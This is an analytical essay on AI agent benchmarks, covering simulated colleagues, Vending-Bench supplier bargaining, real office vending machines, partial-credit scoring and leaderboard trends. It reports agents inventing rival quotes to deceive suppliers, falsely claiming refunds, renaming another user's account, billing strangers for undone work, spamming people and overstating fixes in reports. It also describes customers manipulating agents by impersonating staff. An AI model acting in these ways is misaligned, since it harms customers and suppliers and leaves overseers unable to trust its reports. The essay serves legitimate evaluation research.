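To check the simulated colleagues for errors, Xu et al. examined an early version of all 41 tasks that involved them. They found one faulty attempt, which they traced to an ambiguous role description and fixed. If they read one attempt per task, the error rate was 2.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 13 percent. The top of that range is close to the rate of serious errors that Barres et al. found among τ²-bench's simulated customers. But the colleagues' conversations are much shorter,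 so the model playing them has fewer chances to stop following an instruction.

The paper doesn't define what counts as an error, and some errors may have gone uncounted because they did no harm. In one of its examples, a colleague named Alex tells the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi, "on our frontend team". The agent never contacts her and wrongly treats the task as finished. Alex seems to have made a mistake too, because the paper's staff list gives Chen Xinyi's job as human resources manager. Unless that task had its own staff list, Alex named the wrong team, though the agent needed only her name to contact her.

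The check is reasonable evidence that the simulated colleagues seldom spoil a task by playing their roles badly, but not that real colleagues would answer as promptly, fully and patiently. A real finance director might be on leave, answer one of two questions, or stop replying after the fifth message. The simulated one has no other work, so pestering him has no consequences for the agent. Real colleagues might also help more, for instance by warning the agent about a problem it hadn't asked about.

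Real colleagues would also notice some kinds of misconduct. In one task, an agent could not find the right person on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to that person's. In a real office, the renamed employee would probably complain within minutes.

Xu and colleagues infer from low scores on RocketChat tasks that agents lack communication skills, but the results of the two best agents don't fit this explanation well. Both fully completed 29.1 percent of the 79 tasks that use RocketChat, while one completed 30.3 percent of all tasks and the other 26.3 percent. Having to talk to simulated colleagues may have barely lowered their scores because these colleagues are so easy to deal with.

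A direct test would give people the same profiles and private facts as the simulated colleagues, let them answer during an ordinary working day, and compare the agents' scores with each kind of colleague. The 41 tasks alone would make this a weak test, because one attempt per task with each kind could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, under the assumptions of the 175-task example. In the human studies of simulated customers, people wrote shorter messages and were less forthcoming than many of the models that played them, which suggests looking for the same differences here.

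### When the fixed model disappears

Using one model for every simulated colleague keeps conditions equal only while that model is available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the version that Xu and colleagues used as retired on October 28, 2025, about a year after its release. Requests for it on Anthropic's service now fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so some teams may have kept access longer.

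Anyone who runs TheAgentCompany through Anthropic's service now has to choose a new model, which changes both the simulated colleagues and the grader. This could affect scores substantially. On τ-bench, Seshadri et al. changed the same agent's score by 9 points by changing only the model that played the customer. Xu et al. expect errors to become rarer as stronger models take over the roles, but new scores will still be hard to compare with old ones even if the simulated colleagues make fewer errors.

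The usual remedy is to run several old agents with the new colleagues and measure how much their scores change. This is now difficult because Anthropic has also retired the models behind the second- and third-best agents in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The settings may not carry over either, since Anthropic's recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rejects requests with a non-default temperature.

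Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Benchmark designers could avoid the problem by using an open-weight model for the simulated people and keeping a copy.

### How the suppliers bargain

In the first Vending-Bench, if the agent emails a wholesaler at a real email address, it gets a reply overnight. GPT-4o writes the reply using what Perplexity, an AI search engine, finds about the firm. To order, the agent must send product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge.

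The web data can make a supplier's catalog realistic, but they probably don't show how far the firm would cut its prices for a new customer with one vending machine, so GPT-4o has to make that up. A real wholesaler might also ignore such a small customer, while the simulated suppliers reply by the next morning.

Bargaining matters more in Vending-Bench 2, which added the dishonest suppliers and refund demands described earlier. Honest suppliers also try to charge as much as they can. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or switching suppliers. The agent is prompted to maximize profit and told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

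A high balance may therefore come from good planning or from success in persuading the language model that plays the supplier. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price, a saving of $350 per 1,000 sodas. In another run, according to Andon Labs, the same model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

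Earlier Claude models used similar tactics. Claude World, a website, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 won a 40 percent price cut by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier, though it had also ordered from competitors. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* attributes part of that model's then-record balance to deceiving suppliers and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund.

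Refusing refunds also raises the balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model paid customers a total of $8.54 over six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents compete at one location. A real customer who was refused a refund might dispute the card payment or complain to the building's owner. Andon Labs doesn't mention the seller's reputation among the things that affect sales in Vending-Bench 2.

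### Does lying raise the score?

The invented quotes show that a false claim can accompany a lower price, but not that agents that lie earn more overall. The table lists average balances in Vending-Bench 2 alongside Andon Labs' findings on false claims to suppliers.

| Model | Average balance | False claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
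| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found |

The two models with no recorded lies rank first and last by score, so honesty doesn't prevent a high score. But these models also differ in planning, memory and haggling skill, and any of those differences could hide a benefit of lying.

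Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in Opus 4.7, although it still fixed prices, and that its balance was much lower. The lower balance is not clear evidence that honesty reduces profit, because Opus 4.8 also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

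Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting from "Max" to "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's context window and forced the harness to condense the history more often, which made the model forget things. Opus 4.8's low score therefore has several possible causes besides honesty.

Claude Fable 5 is another counterexample. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, but it still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

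Researchers could measure the reward for lying much more directly, without running a simulated year. They could save the simulation just before Opus 5.5 wrote to the new supplier, then send one email with the invented price and, in a separate run from the same point, another that only asks for $1.00. Repeating each run 50 times would show how much the lie changed the supplier's offer. If the lie made a large difference, the designers could give each supplier a fixed minimum price or have suppliers ask for proof of a rival's quote.

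Lies are hard to count because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule avoids counting memory errors as lies, but it can miss a lie if the harness had already removed the true figure from the context window.

The lies are harder to interpret because the prompt tells the agent to maximize profit. The agent may treat bluffing as allowed, and might behave differently if the company's rules forbade it. Some models also identify the setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so its conduct toward them is uncertain evidence of how it would treat real customers.

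### Vending machines in real offices

Andon Labs has also let agents run real vending machines. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. More than 500 people used them, and total sales exceeded $14,000. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the machines, handled refunds and approved purchases. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though the staff intervened regularly.

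The agents' most common mistake was giving customers too much. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1, and one customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During the same promotion, it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated the cost of the promotional orders at about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. It canceled orders only after someone asked whether it could afford the promotion and it sought advice from Andon Labs.

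In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, recent models deceive suppliers and refuse refunds. The difference could come from the setting, where simulated customers have little chance to charm an agent, or from the models, since the office report predates all the 2026 models in the table. Running the same model version in both settings would help separate the two explanations.

Some failures did occur in both settings:

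- Agents made things up. In simulation they invented rival quotes, while in the offices one described a nonexistent tool for filling an Amazon cart and another named four imaginary members of a pricing team.
- Agents treated ordinary delays as emergencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI in the first Vending-Bench has a real counterpart in an agent with the role of chief executive. When Andon Labs' staff took more than half an hour to deal with refunds, it filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created a string of useless tasks.
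- Agents accepted terrible deals, from fraudulent wholesalers in simulation and from customers in the offices.

The agreement is partly by design, because Andon Labs used its experience with the real machines to write Vending-Bench 2. The benchmark still leaves out much of what went wrong in the offices, where people at every site tried to trick the agents several times a day. Some created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness showed the agent only users' names, so the agent had no good way to tell the impostor from the real employee. The order never went through because a person had to approve it.

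Friendly customers and Andon Labs' staff also helped keep the agents on track by sometimes reminding them to make a profit. A simulated year has no such reminders, so the real machines were easier to run in this respect, though harder in others.

Anthropic describes Project Vend as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and could stock unusual items as well as snacks. Andon Labs helped set up a later machine at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Journalists testing a machine and employees of AI companies have good reason to try to break it, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. The machines are useful for testing how agents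 handle manipulation, but their results are poor estimates of what agents would earn from ordinary shoppers.

### Businesses that must find their own customers

A vending machine in an office has people walking past it. Vending-Bench simulates customers with an equation, so a well-stocked machine with sensible prices will sell something. Two experiments in 2026 removed this built-in demand.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, but together they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Almost every agent also chose to sleep most of the time, much as some agents in the first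 Vending-Bench stopped trading and waited for the next day.

Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have paid. The email blocks and the public complaint show how outsiders can punish bad conduct, which a simulated supplier doesn't do when it accepts a false quote.

Andon Labs' own test followed in December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They could not contact strangers to find customers, and they had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. The table summarizes each business's results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

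| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten every business in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 lost more but was much better at finding buyers, which may matter more over a year than over three days. Astra's $113 lead over Fable is only 1.3 times its standard error, so running five more businesses with each model could easily reverse the order.

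### Why a few businesses cannot validate a benchmark

Results from real businesses would support Vending-Bench scores if models that earn more in simulation also earned more in reality. Make Me a Million-Bench has only three models, which is too few to test this. The real and simulated rankings of three models would match exactly by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

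Each model would also need to be tested at several sites, because the site can determine the result. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports a strong start for an AI-run café in Stockholm. By September, according to Slashdot, Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast. The two businesses differ in city, product and publicity, and any of these could affect the results more than the agent's skill. Testing six models on seven office machines has the same problem, since it gives almost no chance to observe one model in two places.

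A fairer test would assign at least five models at random to similar machines and move each model to a new machine every few weeks, so that no model kept the best location. Every model would need the same harness and the same limits on human help. The researchers would have to record unpaid refunds, false claims and staff interventions as well as profit, since an agent could otherwise rank first by cheating customers or leaving hard decisions to Andon Labs.

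## Partial credit for checkpoints: the arithmetic and the audits of graders

A benchmark that simulates a business can score an agent by the business's bank balance. Office tasks have no such natural measure, so their designers must decide how much credit an unfinished task earns and how to tell whether each part is done. Either decision can change an agent's score even if its work is the same.

### The formula in TheAgentCompany

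Xu and colleagues publish two scores for each agent, both averaged over the 175 tasks. The full completion score, S_full, is 1 for a task if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points won / points possible) + 0.5 × S_full

The agent in the sprint-management task earned 4 of 8 points: two for moving the issues, one for messaging colleagues and one of the two for the code coverage step. Its partial score is 0.5 × 4/8, or 0.25, which is easy to misread as a quarter of the points.

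On an eight-point task, each of the first seven points adds 0.0625 to the score, so an agent with seven points scores 0.44. The eighth point adds nine times as much and brings the score to 1. Xu and colleagues chose this rule to reward finishing. Khanal and colleagues' graceful degradation score adds up the weights of completed subtasks, with no bonus for finishing.

### What the published averages hide

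Inverting the formula gives the average share of points an agent won. If F is the agent's average full completion score and P is its average partial score, that share is 2P − F across all tasks and (2P − 2F)/(1 − F) on the tasks it failed. The table applies this to the five best agents that use OpenHands.

| Model | Full completion | Partial completion | Points won, all tasks | Points won, failed tasks |
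|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 47% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 45% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 25% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes entirely from the tasks it finished. On the tasks it failed, it earned a slightly smaller share of the available points than the two Claude models did. But each agent failed a different set of tasks, and if an agent finishes more of the easy ones, the tasks it fails will be harder.

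The recovered shares are approximate because the scoring software overrides the checkpoints and gives full credit when the final result is correct but a grader has misjudged an intermediate step. Some points therefore belong to checkpoints that the grader marked as failed, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### Why the two scores can tell different stories

Suppose every task has five equally weighted checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with probability 0.8. On average, it earns 80 percent of the points but completes only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the tasks. The table also shows results for a probability of 0.9 and for tasks with 20 checkpoints.

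| Chance of passing a checkpoint | Points won | Tasks completed (5 checkpoints) | S_partial (5 checkpoints) | Tasks completed (20 checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 0.56 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 0.75 | 12% |

The same improvement could appear in a report as a gain of 10 points or as a tenfold increase in completed tasks.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. An agent that completed 60 percent of the five-checkpoint tasks and passed no checkpoints on the rest would earn 60 percent of the points, compared with 80 percent for the agent with a 0.8 chance at each checkpoint. But it would complete nearly twice as many tasks.

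Real checkpoints are not independent. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 long web-browsing tasks with an average of 6.1 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9 percent of the criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, it would have met all of them on about 10 percent of tasks, but it did so on 44.5 percent, including 97.8 percent of the easy tasks and 11.0 percent of the hard ones. Readers therefore can't work out the share of tasks with perfect results from the average share of criteria met, or the reverse, so a benchmark needs to publish both.

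### The arguments for and against partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when nearly every attempt fails. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models one attempt at each of 46 command-line tasks. The reward for a task is a weighted average of its subtask scores:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/(w₁ + … + w_K)

K is the number of subtasks, each r is a score from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight. Ten of the models completed no task perfectly, so full completion could not distinguish between them. But 62.8 percent of all attempts earned a reward between 0.05 and 0.95.

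Partial credit can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare two agents. If checkpoints pass or fail independently, reliably telling an agent with a 0.8 chance of passing each checkpoint from one with a 0.9 chance would take about 53 five-checkpoint tasks when scoring by full completion and 40 when scoring by the share of points. With 20 checkpoints per task, the numbers are about 77 and 10. Partial credit would save fewer tasks on a real benchmark, where checkpoints in the same task tend to pass or fail together.

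Partial credit can break a tie between models without making the resulting order reliable. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each passed one task, with average rewards of 0.27 and 0.32. If rewards vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.35 (an assumed value), the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 without pairing scores by task, which is larger than the 0.05 gap.

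Li and colleagues count a reward of 0.95 as a pass in their main results, which doubles the average pass rate from 3.2 to 6.4 percent. Pass rates and average rewards had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the choice of measure can change a model's rank.

Checkpoints can also show a developer where agents stop. In the sprint task, they point to the coverage script. The developer needs the result for each checkpoint to see this, because an agent could earn a total of four points in several ways. Even those results may not explain the failure. Jang and colleagues had to examine the attempts to find that Claude Opus 4.6 often kept gathering information until it ran out of steps, without producing the document the user wanted.

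The main objection to partial credit is that half-finished work may be worthless. In one task in TheAgentCompany, the agent has to run a database server, and it earns one point for copying the code, three for building the program and two for starting the server. An agent that stops after the build gets a partial score of 0.33, but no server is running. In other tasks, partial work is still useful. For example, the sprint agent's colleagues learned about their unfinished issues even though nobody got a report.

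Designers can handle this problem separately for each task. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives partial credit but sets the reward to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. Harmful work still scores no lower than no work, although a bank would much prefer an agent that did nothing to one that sent money to the wrong account.

Weights are another weakness, because they depend on the designer's judgement. In the tax form task, answering the 16 questions is worth five points and contacting the right finance director is worth three. Someone else might give the conversation one point, or none, because its purpose is to get the form right. Xu and colleagues had someone who did not write the tasks check that the weights were consistent across the benchmark. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that benchmark designers report their partial-credit rules and where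 the weights come from. If they also publish the result for each checkpoint, readers can try equal weights and see whether the ranking changes.

Agents can also collect points for easy early steps. One project-management task gives one of its five points for opening the analytics page, so an agent that does nothing else gets a partial score of 0.10. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by giving little weight to the simple checks that agents can see and most of the weight to harder hidden ones.

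*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) averages 27 checkpoints per task, and its reviewers check that each one marks real progress. The best agent tested still had a partial score of 54.8 percent while completing only 20.6 percent of the tasks. A designer could measure how many points are easy to earn by running a simple agent, such as one that opens every page the task mentions and then stops.

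### Problems with TheAgentCompany's graders

Both kinds of score assume that the graders are right. In May 2026, Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, published its own version of 34 of TheAgentCompany's tasks. Its developers report that many of the original graders have problems. One compares text strings and rejects correct numerical answers over minor formatting differences. Another, for a task about grading an exam, fails agents for omitting results that the instructions never requested. A third, for questions about a research paper, is very strict. The developers added an optional grader for some tasks. For a database exercise, for example, a language model can judge the answers instead of an exact file comparison.

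The developers also published a task-by-task comparison with an earlier result from the original benchmark. It is easy to misread because the original column appears to use S_partial, while the Inspect column appears to show the plain share of checkpoints. On a task about building a small database, the original score is 0.44 and the Inspect score is 0.88. These are the rounded values of half of 7/8 and 7/8, so both agents probably earned seven of the eight points.

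Over the 34 tasks, the original column averages 22 percent and the Inspect column 36 percent. Doubling every original score below 1 puts the columns on roughly the same scale and raises the original average to 29 percent. The original agent completed five tasks in full, and the Inspect agent completed four.

The remaining differences are weak evidence about the graders. The original column comes from Claude Sonnet 4 and the Inspect column from Claude Haiku 4.5, in different harnesses, with one attempt per task. On a task about writing a job description, the scores are 1.00 and 0.00, and the difference could come from the model, the harness, the grader or chance. Inspect Evals also uses the agent's own model as the grader by default, so Haiku graded some of its own work. A fair test would run both versions of the graders on the same saved files.

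Xu and colleagues reviewed and tested their graders before release, with three to five contributors checking each one. In the 51 tasks that use a language model for grading, the grader looks for keywords first and calls the model only if that check fails. The model should catch some correct answers with unexpected wording, but bad answers that pass the keyword check still get credit. They do not report how often the model's grades matched human grades, so their conclusion that concerns about it "should be dismissed" is premature.

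A grader that inspects only the end result can also accept the wrong method. In the case of the agent that renamed another RocketChat user, a grader that looked for a message to someone with the right name would have found one, although the real contact had never received the question. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the agent won any points this way. The grader could prevent this by checking the account's permanent identifier instead of its display name, and confirming that the agent had not altered any other accounts.

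### How often graders are wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

The audit found that 15.3 percent of the failing grades were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0. In 10.7 percent of the attempts, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected it. In another 4.7 percent, the task was broken, for example because a website required visitors to prove they were human. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for.

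Dong and colleagues found that the graders wrongly failed 5 of 23 attempts on WebArena but none of 24 on WorkArena, which tests agents on office software by checking its records. The WorkArena result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent.

If 10.7 percent of the failures a grader records are actually successes, and it never accepts bad work, an agent that scores 30 percent has completed about 37.5 percent of its tasks. The correction is larger for weaker agents, which have more recorded failures, so a 10-point gap between two agents would shrink to about 9 points. Their order would stay the same if this error rate were the same for both, but it may differ if one agent happens to use the answer format that the grader checks for.

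Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not count bad work that graders had accepted. Several examples show that this happens as well:

- Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. Its database check can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing.
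- *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports that in early trials its language-model grader gave points for empty outputs and for work with missing files. Its designers now send suspicious scores to a second model, which can cancel them. This can only lower scores, so it does not help an agent whose good work the first model rejected.
- The *OSWorld 2.0* team describes a loophole in which a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the stops on the way would also accept a driving route.

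Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, came closest to the direct test that the Inspect Evals comparison lacks. They reran the graders from Agents' Last Exam on saved work by five models on the benchmark's professional tasks. Each model had 15 to 24 recorded passes, of which two to nine became failures. One or two of each model's recorded failures became passes.

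When Sediqin and colleagues ran the graders five times on the same files, the graders gave the same verdict every time. But the saved files may have lacked something present during the original grading, so some of the changed verdicts could be mistakes in the second grading.

Sediqin and colleagues then traced where the answers in successful attempts came from. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 of 21 passes had no traceable computation, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. In most of these cases, the agent wrote a correct value that did not appear in anything it had read or in any command's output. The researchers checked by hand all 49 GPT-5.6 Sol attempts that they had flagged, including failed ones, and upheld every verdict. They do not treat these findings as proof that the model intended to cheat. A grader that receives only the final value cannot determine whether the agent did the required calculation.

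### All criteria or nothing

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule than TheAgentCompany's partial score. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote an average of four criteria per task, such as the correct value of a financial ratio, and left out anything merely desirable. An agent passes a task only if it meets all its criteria. Vidgen and colleagues argue that work missing an essential part is incomplete.

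The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0 percent of its attempts and met an average of 39.5 percent of the criteria. It therefore met an average of about 20 percent of the criteria on the attempts it failed. Partial credit adds less information here than on longer checklists, because 92 of the tasks have a single criterion.

A language model grades each criterion separately. Vidgen and colleagues compared its verdicts with 747 labels from experts who had not seen the verdicts, and the two matched 98.5 percent of the time. The model wrongly rejected 1.9 percent of the criteria that an agent had met and wrongly accepted 1.3 percent of those the agent had missed.

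Small errors like these add up under an all-or-nothing rule. If errors on different criteria are independent, the grader will wrongly fail about 7 percent of attempts that meet all four criteria. An average across the criteria would be off by much less. The grader made no mistakes on the 480 model answers the experts wrote, so the errors seem to arise with less tidy work.

The criteria can be wrong as well as the grader. Experts who had not worked on the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch. Their attempts exposed minor problems with the instructions, criteria or other task data in 10 percent of those tasks. Vidgen and colleagues then applied the fixes to the rest of the benchmark.

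### Criteria ranked by importance

Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, wanted to grade finer points of engineering without letting a trivial omission fail an attempt. Their 60 software tasks have 1,287 criteria, most of which the task writers rated by severity. Only the 374 criteria in the top two categories can fail an attempt. The others help describe the attempt's quality but do not affect the published pass rate.

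More than half of the decisive criteria concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned the user about a risk or reported its work truthfully. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed after opening its report by saying it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. A score based on the number of repairs would have favoured Opus.

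This design replaces numerical weights with a decision about which criteria are essential, and that decision also takes judgement. A critic could reasonably argue that the fraud-label repairs were worth more than a careful report. The grader gives its verdicts without seeing the severities, so anyone with the stored verdicts can apply a different rule without regrading the work.

The table compares the measured agreement between graders and people on three benchmarks.

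| Benchmark | Requirement for a pass | Human labels | Agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | All criteria | 747 verdicts on criteria | 98.5% |
| Odysseys | All criteria | 120 attempts | 92.3% on criteria, 92.6% on whole tasks |
| sudo L7 | All criteria in the top two categories | 293 verdicts on criteria | 85 to 86% |

The lower figure for sudo L7 does not mean its graders are worse. Two engineers agreed with each other on only 85 percent of the same verdicts, because it is harder to agree on whether an agent questioned a flawed request than on whether it calculated a ratio correctly. Vidgen and colleagues report no comparable figure for two experts.

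The sudo L7 comparison probably overstates agreement between the engineers and the graders, because when the three candidate graders were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own. The comparison also covers only five tasks, and GPT-6 Sol, which produces the published scores, was not one of the three graders.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

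κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The labels for APEX-Agents give a kappa of 0.96. For *Odysseys*, Jang and colleagues report 0.79 on individual criteria and 0.85 on whole tasks, but only 0.51 for a language model that judged each attempt as a whole without a list of criteria. This comparison is biased towards the criteria because the people who supplied the human labels worked from the same list.

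The choice between these two grading methods would also change the order of two models on a leaderboard. With the list of criteria, GPT-5.4 had perfect results on 33.5 percent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31.0 percent. With the overall judgement, GPT-5.4 passed 21.5 percent and Sonnet 25.0 percent. Both gaps are small enough that chance could explain either order.

Changing only the grading model can have a similar effect on partial scores. In part of *Bank-World*, a Claude Opus model had the most full passes with either of two graders. It also had the highest average reward with one grader, but with the other it fell 0.005 behind a Gemini model. The reversal is too small to matter in practice, but it shows why a narrow lead in average reward needs checking with a second grader.

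Clearer criteria can make graders agree more often. *LH-Bench* (2026) compared eight criteria written by a language model with four written by experts for a task that turns a visual design into code. The experts replaced vague questions about good planning with ones graders could answer from the record, such as whether the agent created a particular file before writing the components. Agreement between graders, measured by kappa, rose by 0.15. The experts also changed the number of criteria and their weights, so the new wording may not account for the whole improvement. A precise question can also measure the wrong thing, since an agent may plan well without creating that file first.

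## Leaderboards over time: what the errors do to measured progress

Claims about how quickly agents are improving rely on comparing scores from different months. Chance affects every score, and between two dates researchers may have upgraded the harness, repaired a grader or replaced the model that plays a simulated colleague. Any of these changes can look like progress or hide it.

### TheAgentCompany

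In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues reported a best full completion score of 24.0 percent (42 of 175 tasks), for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third version, the best score is 30.3 percent (53 tasks), for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two runs were independent, the gain of 6.3 points has a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from −3 to +16 points.

The two models came out about five months apart, so as an annual rate the interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 37. That range includes both stagnation and a pace that would take the best agent past 60 percent within a year. Pairing the results by task would reduce the standard error slightly, to 3.7 points under the assumptions of the 175-task example, but the gain would still not be statistically significant.

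The harness also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in OpenHands 0.14.2, while the two best models ran in version 0.28.1, which Xu and colleagues adopted to support newer models. They kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet's old score in the table, so the 6.3 points include any effect of the newer harness. One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the newer version would have cost about $1,100 and given a first estimate of that effect.

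A record score also tends to rise as researchers test more models, even if none is better than the last. Suppose twelve agents have the same true score and each makes one run, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, the highest of the twelve scores will be about 4 points above the true score.

The cost figures in the same table changed more than the scores. The leading agent's cost per task fell from $6.30 to $4.20, and its cost per fully completed task fell from about $26 to $14. A company deciding whether to use an agent might care more about these savings than about 11 extra tasks.

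The paper's table contains no model from 2026, and the paper does not establish whether anyone has run one on all 175 tasks. Xu and colleagues keep a separate public repository of results, so the table may not be the latest record. The developers of the Inspect Evals version tested Claude Haiku 4.5, but only on 34 tasks and in a different harness. A plot of the paper's best score up to December 2026 would be flat from 2025 onward only because the table has no new entries.

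A new entry's score would not be directly comparable with earlier scores, because Anthropic has retired the model that simulated the colleagues and helped with grading.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced the first Vending-Bench in November 2025. The two versions have different limits and scoring rules, so joining their scores into one series would require running the same models on both.

Version 2 has a much fuller history. Andon Labs' leaderboard listed 63 models in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra first. By 15 November, according to 新智元, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead. The table lists five models that have held first place. It assumes that the published ± figures are standard errors, which Andon Labs doesn't confirm, and that Gemini 4 Carbon's balance varies as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

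| Model | Average balance | Gain over the row above | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $2,919 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $245 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $4,333 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $970 | 0.6 |

No single step is statistically significant, but the rise from the first row to the last is 4.9 standard errors, or more if the ± figures are standard deviations. The best agents got better at this simulation during 2026, although the averages do not establish which releases brought the improvement.

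A model's rank is a poor measure of progress because it depends on which other models Andon Labs has tested. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $9,628, which placed it twelfth on the November leaderboard but would have placed it fourth in September.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record holders' scores and finds a gain of $822 a month. The line accounts for 95 percent of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.95), but part of this good fit is automatic because records can only go up. The line leaves out newer models that did worse than older ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which earned $9,235 against Opus 5's $11,182. A line through every Anthropic release would rise more slowly.

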